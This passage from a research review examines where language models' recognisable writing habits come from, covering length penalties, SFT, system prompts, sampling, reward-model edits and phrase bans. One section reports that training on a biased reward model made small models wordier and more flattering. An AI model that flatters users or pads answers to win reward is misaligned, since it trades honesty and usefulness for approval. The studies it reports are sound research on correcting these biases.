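For the first, they collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine large models (versions of Claude, GPT-5.6, GLM and Kimi) and essays and some chats from five small open ones. They counted features that earlier research had linked to difficult reading, such as:

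- three or more nouns in a row
- nouns used as verbs ("calendar it")
- verbs that normally need a living subject, used with a thing (a problem that "bites")
- clauses without an optional "that" ("the book the professor wrote")

To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues translated every sentence into Japanese and back, then counted the features again. Rare word pairs became less common in text from almost all the large models, as did most of the other features. But translation tends to replace unusual wording in anyone's writing, so the models' texts also need to be compared with human writing. All nine large models used more rare word pairs than people did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs of that kind. The human texts used for these two features were high-scoring essays by US school students, and adult professionals might write more densely. The researchers did not test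 how well readers understood the models' texts.

The evidence for the cause is weaker. In the open Olmo 3 family, translation changed the base model's text least, the Instruct model's more and the Think model's most. Karouzos and colleagues report that Instruct and Think went through the same RLVR stage, so the gap between them more likely comes from their other training data, or from Think reasoning before it answers, than from RLVR itself. Think also ran under a different system prompt, because its chat template discarded the one the researchers had written.

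In the second study, Clark and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. The reward for a properly formatted sentence was:

reward = 1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

Most events had two correct phrasings that differed by one token. The researchers varied λ, the penalty for length, and trained the model with and without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without either penalty, three runs ended up anywhere between never and always choosing the shorter phrasing, so rewarding correctness alone had no consistent effect. Adding any length penalty made the model drop an optional "that" more than 98% of the time.

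The second penalty made this shift more gradual. When that penalty has a weight of 0.04, the RLHF formula predicts that a λ of 0.01 multiplies the odds of a phrasing one token shorter by exp(0.01/0.04), or about 1.3, and that a λ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 12.

The preference spread to other sentences with an optional "that". It spread to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only when the second penalty was not applied. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's hypothesis that penalising length favours compressed grammar. Outsiders don't know whether the leading commercial models were trained with a comparable length penalty. Newer models are also not necessarily denser. Claude Opus 5.5 had lower values than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features.

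The Olmo 3 checkpoints that skipped SFT and DPO would allow a cleaner test of whether rewards for correctness can produce dense prose on their own. The test would be to count the same features in their output.

### Copying the example answers

SFT is the simplest explanation, since a model that imitates example answers should pick up their style. Sun and colleagues tested this on open models. When they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could tell their outputs apart with only 59.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma, the accuracy was 98.9%. The examples had largely overridden the differences left by pretraining, and they could also create differences between initially identical models.

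Some features keep changing after SFT, though. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared matching checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Many differences in form between the two became pronounced at SFT. By the end of RLVR, they differed even more in headings and in stock openings and closings, but less in how often they used lists. Meanwhile, the average distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR.

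The relative effects of SFT and DPO can change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model chooses from, while OLMo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT reduced branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In *Narrative Flattening*, the relative effects of the two stages depended on the source of the stories.

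SFT is also a better explanation of how a style passes from one model to the next than of where it began. The earliest assistants learned mostly from human-written examples, few of which are public.

### System prompts and sampling settings

Chatbot companies usually add a system prompt that users don't see, and it can have a large effect on style. The "Nerdy" prompt, for example, had a large effect on how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins. Researchers can isolate this effect by replaying the same user messages under different system prompts. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a test in which three commercial and open models received 100 scripts of 100 user messages each under a default, a sarcastic and a cold persona. Because the user messages stay the same, differences between the personas come from the system prompt.

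However, the style can appear without a system prompt. The models in Freeburg's essay test had none, and several used em dashes at rates well above the human average. Instructions also don't remove a model's own style entirely. After Sun and colleagues told post-trained open models to write in plain text only, a classifier still identified the models 91.4% of the time. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models samples of ordinary people's writing to imitate. The samples helped, but the models struggled to reproduce personal styles, especially informal ones.

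Sampling settings such as temperature control how often a model picks less probable tokens. If they caused the style, one model should write quite differently at different temperatures. In Sun and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could identify which of five temperatures had produced a text only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* found no systematic effect of temperature on its grammatical measures. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) tested a detector on text generated at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. The detector became only slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, and variety of vocabulary remained its most useful clue.

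Sampling matters more for how predictable the text is. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) found that broader sampling brings machine text statistically closer to human text, and that above a temperature of about 1.2 machine text can become more erratic than human text. At the opposite extreme, when Freeburg's base models always picked the most probable token, 94% of their continuations fell into heavy repetition. Random sampling prevented this in the two models tested. A bad setting can therefore produce repetitive text without any post-training, but it doesn't explain why a model prefers certain words or layouts at ordinary settings.

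### Do readers simply tire of it?

Perhaps the habits are ordinary, and readers notice them only because they see so much text from the same few models. Suppose a weekly newspaper columnist uses the same contrast in a third of all columns. Someone who reads every column will see it about 17 times a year. If a chatbot uses the contrast at the same rate, someone who reads 20 of its answers a day will see it more than 2,400 times a year.

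This argument predicts that people will like individual samples of model prose but dislike it in bulk. The results in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) fit that prediction. People compared scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases and favoured the paraphrases overall, though some expressed generally negative views of model writing. But these readers may have disliked the idea of machine writing more than the prose, and they were often unsure which text was which.

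Experience with prose also seems to matter. In blind comparisons reported in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), college-educated general readers rated writing by prompted models above that of expert human writers. Readers with graduate training in creative writing liked a passage less the more easily an automatic detector could identify it as machine-written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the models' writing, with predicted win rates of 70% among general readers and 58% among trained readers. The trained readers may have seen more model prose, or they may read more closely. Neither study varied how much model prose people had read beforehand, so neither tests the argument directly.

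Repetition could explain why a habit becomes annoying to readers, and why a chatbot may overuse it even at the rate people do. But repetition can't explain differences in the text itself, such as Llama 3.2 using "nuanced" more often after post-training than in its base version.

### Which design can rule out which cause

A study can rule out a cause only for the habit and the models it tested. Where the table names no study, the design is a proposal.

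| Study design | Cause it can rule out | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare model texts with human answers to the same assignments | The topic and genre | The model's rate still differs from the human one |
| Give the same prompts to base and post-trained versions (Mahapatra) | Post-training | Both versions have the habit at the same rate |
| Compare checkpoints from successive training stages (*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*) | Later stages | The habit is at full strength before they begin |
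| Pretrain two models on the same text, with and without Markdown | Markdown | Em dashes are equally common in both |
| Fine-tune copies of one base model on different answers (Sun and colleagues) | Pretraining, as the source of a difference between the copies | The copies write differently |
| Apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model (Karouzos and colleagues) | SFT and preference data, as necessary causes | The habit appears without them |
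| Change only the length penalty (Clark and colleagues) | The length penalty | The habit is as common without it |
| Replay the same user messages under different system prompts (*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*) | The system prompt | The habit is equally common under every prompt |
| Sample one model at several temperatures (*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*) | Sampling settings | The habit is equally common at each temperature |
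| Randomly assign readers to see a little or a lot of model prose, then have them rate the same text | Repeated exposure | Both groups give similar ratings |
| Retrain without the suspected examples or reward | Those examples or that reward | The habit is as strong as before |

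## What happens when the reward or the training data is changed

If a reward or a set of examples causes a writing habit, changing it should change the habit. Such an experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation, but removing a habit doesn't show where it came from, because training can remove a habit, such as overusing "delve", that it didn't cause. The most informative experiments train the same model twice, with and without the suspected signal, and compare what the two versions write.

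### Editing a reward model

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, remove biases from a finished reward model without retraining it. A reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, h. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

reward = w · h + constant

The method changes only the weights, w, in three steps:

1. Find where a feature such as length shows up in h. The researchers take preference pairs from the Skywork collection and train a small network on the difference between the two answers' h. They reserve one of the network's internal values for each feature. The value for length learns from differences in word count and from answers that have been made longer or shorter on purpose. A separate term absorbs changes common to all the rewrites.
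2. Calculate the direction, C, in which h tends to move as the feature increases, and subtract some of the part of w that points that way: new w = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C. Suppose lengthening an answer moves h by exactly C and adds 0.4 points to the reward. With λ at 0.5 it would add 0.2 points, and with λ at 1 it would add nothing. For each feature, the researchers pick the λ that changes scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out pairs within a set limit.
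3. Choose the edits for a new collection of answers. The method ranks features by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines several edits. It doesn't need to know which answers people preferred.

After the edits, average accuracy across five open reward models rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the correct answer is the plainer one. On a set of Arena votes in which style and preference conflict, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. These tests concentrate on cases where a bias does harm, so they provide little evidence about whether the edits make the models worse elsewhere.

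Wang and colleagues measured that drawback for a different method, which changes the training data. They estimated how each Skywork training pair affected their reward model's performance on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, then reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on Easy ones, so the gap between them shrank from 45 points to 17 while overall accuracy barely changed. Some loss on Easy pairs is to be expected, because the old model's bias had helped it there.

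This is fairly direct evidence that the bias depends on particular preference pairs. Weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, so the pairs seem to matter more than the peculiarities of one model.

### From the reward to the prose

Liu and colleagues also trained two small open language models with reinforcement learning, using either the original or the edited version of one reward model. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers:

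| | Words per answer | Unnecessary verbosity | Flattery | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 274 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 4.24 |
| Original reward | 331 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 4.29 |
| Edited reward | 285 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 4.53 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 301 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 3.85 |
| Original reward | 318 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 4.02 |
| Edited reward | 291 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 4.01 |

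Qwen's answers grew by 57 words when trained on the original reward and by 11 when trained on the edited one. If the runs differed in nothing else, the biases that the edit removed account for about four-fifths of the growth. The edit combined several corrections, so the preference for length may not be responsible for all of that. The experiment also can't explain the 274 words Qwen was already writing, which came from earlier training.

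An experiment like this is informative only if the edit changes the reward. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for neurons in a reward model whose activity rises or falls with one of five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks. They held those neurons at their median values while the model scored answers. They then used scores from FsfairX, one of the reward models that favoured "not X, but Y" in Mandarin, with and without this edit, to choose preference pairs for DPO. Llama 3 8B's answers became 20% longer with the original scores and 19% longer with the edited ones.

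The edit barely changed the reward model's preference for length. On test pairs where the shorter answer was better, FsfairX's accuracy went from 77.9% to 78.0%. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that preference as a cause of the longer answers.

Subtracting a small penalty for every character worked much better on these pairs, raising accuracy to 85.1%, and Llama's answers ended up 4% shorter than before DPO. They won 46.9% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 49.7% when Llama was trained on the original scores, but did better than that version once the comparison was corrected for length. This shows that answer length responds to the reward. It is weaker evidence about why answers originally grew longer, because a strong enough penalty would shorten them whatever the cause.

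### Changing how a rubric is used

Developers can also have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as plot and character. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used rubrics to train the open model Qwen3-4B to write short stories. With ordinary rubric rewards, the judge sees the whole list and gives each story a score. In the revised method, a frozen copy of the starting model compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A new criterion enters every 100 training steps and receives half of the total weight, while the earlier ones share the other half. In a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and an average of three on the older ones, gets

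½ × 5/7 + ½ × 3/7 = 0.57

The researchers scored the models' stories for repeated phrases, with lower scores meaning less repetition:

| Model | Repetition score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 11.51 |
| Ordinary rubric rewards | 13.58 |
| Revised method | 7.52 |

Ordinary rubric rewards increased repetition by 18%, and some stories contained stray strings of symbols. The judge evidently didn't penalise these faults enough. The revised method cut repetition to 35% below its starting level. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the starting model's in 70.5% of comparisons.

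The starting model had never been trained on either reward, so neither could have caused its original repetition. The revised method still removed about a third of that repetition. This shows that the design of a reward can create or reduce repetition, but it does not explain why the starting model repeated itself.

The repetition scores also don't separate the effect of the paired comparisons from that of the gradual introduction of criteria, so it is unclear which part of the revised method helped. In a test of story quality, the comparisons mattered more. Stories by a model trained with comparisons alone beat the starting model's 69.6% of the time, against 55.7% with gradual criteria alone and 73.9% with both. Another experiment shows why a fixed target can be harmful. Models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked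 around step 100 and then declined.

### Fine-tuning on human prose

Changing the example answers can have a much larger effect on style than correcting a reward. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, compete with language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. The writers also judged the passages, excluding their own, without knowing who had written them. When the models were prompted without fine-tuning, the judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the model's passage in 62%.

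*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a closely related study, shows that fine-tuning largely removed the familiar machine style. A detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Measurable features of style, above all the density of clichés, explained 16.4% of trained readers' aversion to easily detected writing among the prompted passages, but no significant part of it after fine-tuning. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because three commercial models were prompted while only ChatGPT was fine-tuned, and for just 30 of the 50 authors.

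Further training on books can replace the assistant style, so that style is not a fixed property of ChatGPT's underlying model. The results don't show that the clichés came from the examples in OpenAI's original SFT, because training on a novelist's collected works would probably have displaced them even if they came from raters or a reward model. Each fine-tuned model also imitated a single author, so the results can't show whether a general assistant trained on varied human prose would write a better email.

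The amount of human text matters too. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by how often two answers to the same question match. If half of a group answers yes and half answers no, two people's answers match 50% of the time. If a model answers yes 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, which is 1.64 times the human rate. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's.

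On three opinion surveys, three of the four open models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning on human answers made it less varied. On one survey its ratio rose to 2.22 before falling again. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. When writing computer programs, two models were initially more varied than people and two were less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

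A loss of variety after SFT may therefore mean only that the examples were too few or too uniform. The researchers also prove that a model whose predictions are close enough to the human distribution can't differ much from it in variety. But their experiments cover survey answers and code, and in prose a model has far more ways to match the human distribution on average while still getting a particular phrase wrong.

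### When imitation overshoots

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) took 3,021 comments that 61 experienced teachers had written on students' essays and fine-tuned two small open models on the comments for half of the writing assignments. Questions appeared in 27% of the teachers' comments in the training data and in 41.5% of the fine-tuned models' comments. The models also repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did and relied on stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?"

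This matters for the argument about raters because the fine-tuning used no reward or preference data. Both models had already gone through post-training, but models that Tan and colleagues only prompted for comments asked fewer questions than the teachers, so the excess is unlikely to be left over from earlier preference training. SFT can make a pattern more common than it is in the examples, at least when the examples are few. Some of the difference could come from the essays, since the models commented on assignments they hadn't trained on.

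The fine-tuned Qwen model's comments overlapped more in wording than the teachers' did (0.433 versus 0.270). Their average similarity in meaning, a standard measure of variety, was almost the same (0.249 for the model and 0.246 for the teachers), so that measure alone would not have shown the gap.

Tan and colleagues also tried DPO, with a teacher's comment as the preferred answer and a model's comment as the rejected one in every pair. The training loss collapsed almost immediately because the two kinds of comment were easy to tell apart by style. The mix of comments changed little, and the models still produced too many corrections and too few questions compared with the teachers.

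### Banning a habit

Developers can also suppress a habit without looking for its source, as OpenAI did when it told Codex not to mention goblins. Antislop (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, is a more systematic method. It targets expressions that are far more common in model output than in human text, including character names, sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly", and formulas such as "It's not X, it's Y".

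Antislop suppresses listed phrases in two ways. The first is a sampler that checks the text as the model generates it, blocks any listed phrase and draws a replacement. This requires access to the model's token probabilities but leaves the model unchanged. The second, final token preference optimisation, fine-tunes the model to avoid the tokens that produce listed phrases. It was about 90% effective at suppressing them and reduced quality by less than 1%. These results don't show where the phrases came from, because both methods act on the phrases directly and should work whatever their origin.

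A banned habit may also make way for another. To test this, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* compared ways of making names more varied in 44,782 stories by 20 open and commercial models. Its main measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name. The researchers split this figure between names that were already common (at least 2% of a model's characters) and all others:

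| Method | Names already common | Other names | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.3% | 7.3% |
| Ban the model's 20 most frequent names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Choose among candidates, rejecting frequent names | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The averages leave out one model that rarely named its characters. Banning names shifted some of the repetition to other names. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, stopped using "Tiber" but called 44 characters "Hemlock". The paper describes the new names as concentrating "just as heavily", but its averages show that only about a sixth of the lost repetition returned in other names. Another drawback of the ban was that the models began to invent names. The share of characters in English stories whose first name appears in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

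The ban backfired for Llama 3.3 70B, the omitted model. It had used proper names in only 12% of its stories. When given a list of names to avoid, it started naming characters and repeatedly used "Zorvath" (78 times) and "Zephyrine" (73 times).

Fine-tuning against a list has similar limits. A version of Gemma trained with Antislop avoided the listed names but used others more often. It also used its most common opening for English stories half as often, but its most common Spanish opening was unchanged. If a single reward or set of examples caused all these habits, removing it might weaken them together, whereas training against a list suppresses only the expressions on it.

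The method in the last row of the table has the model write a story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program keeps a running count of names and rejects any set containing one that has become too frequent. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the count. Leaving blanks and choosing among the five sets by their stated probabilities reduced repetition by 89% on its own, whereas telling the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. The models could evidently produce many other names, so training had made "Elara" the default without removing the alternatives.
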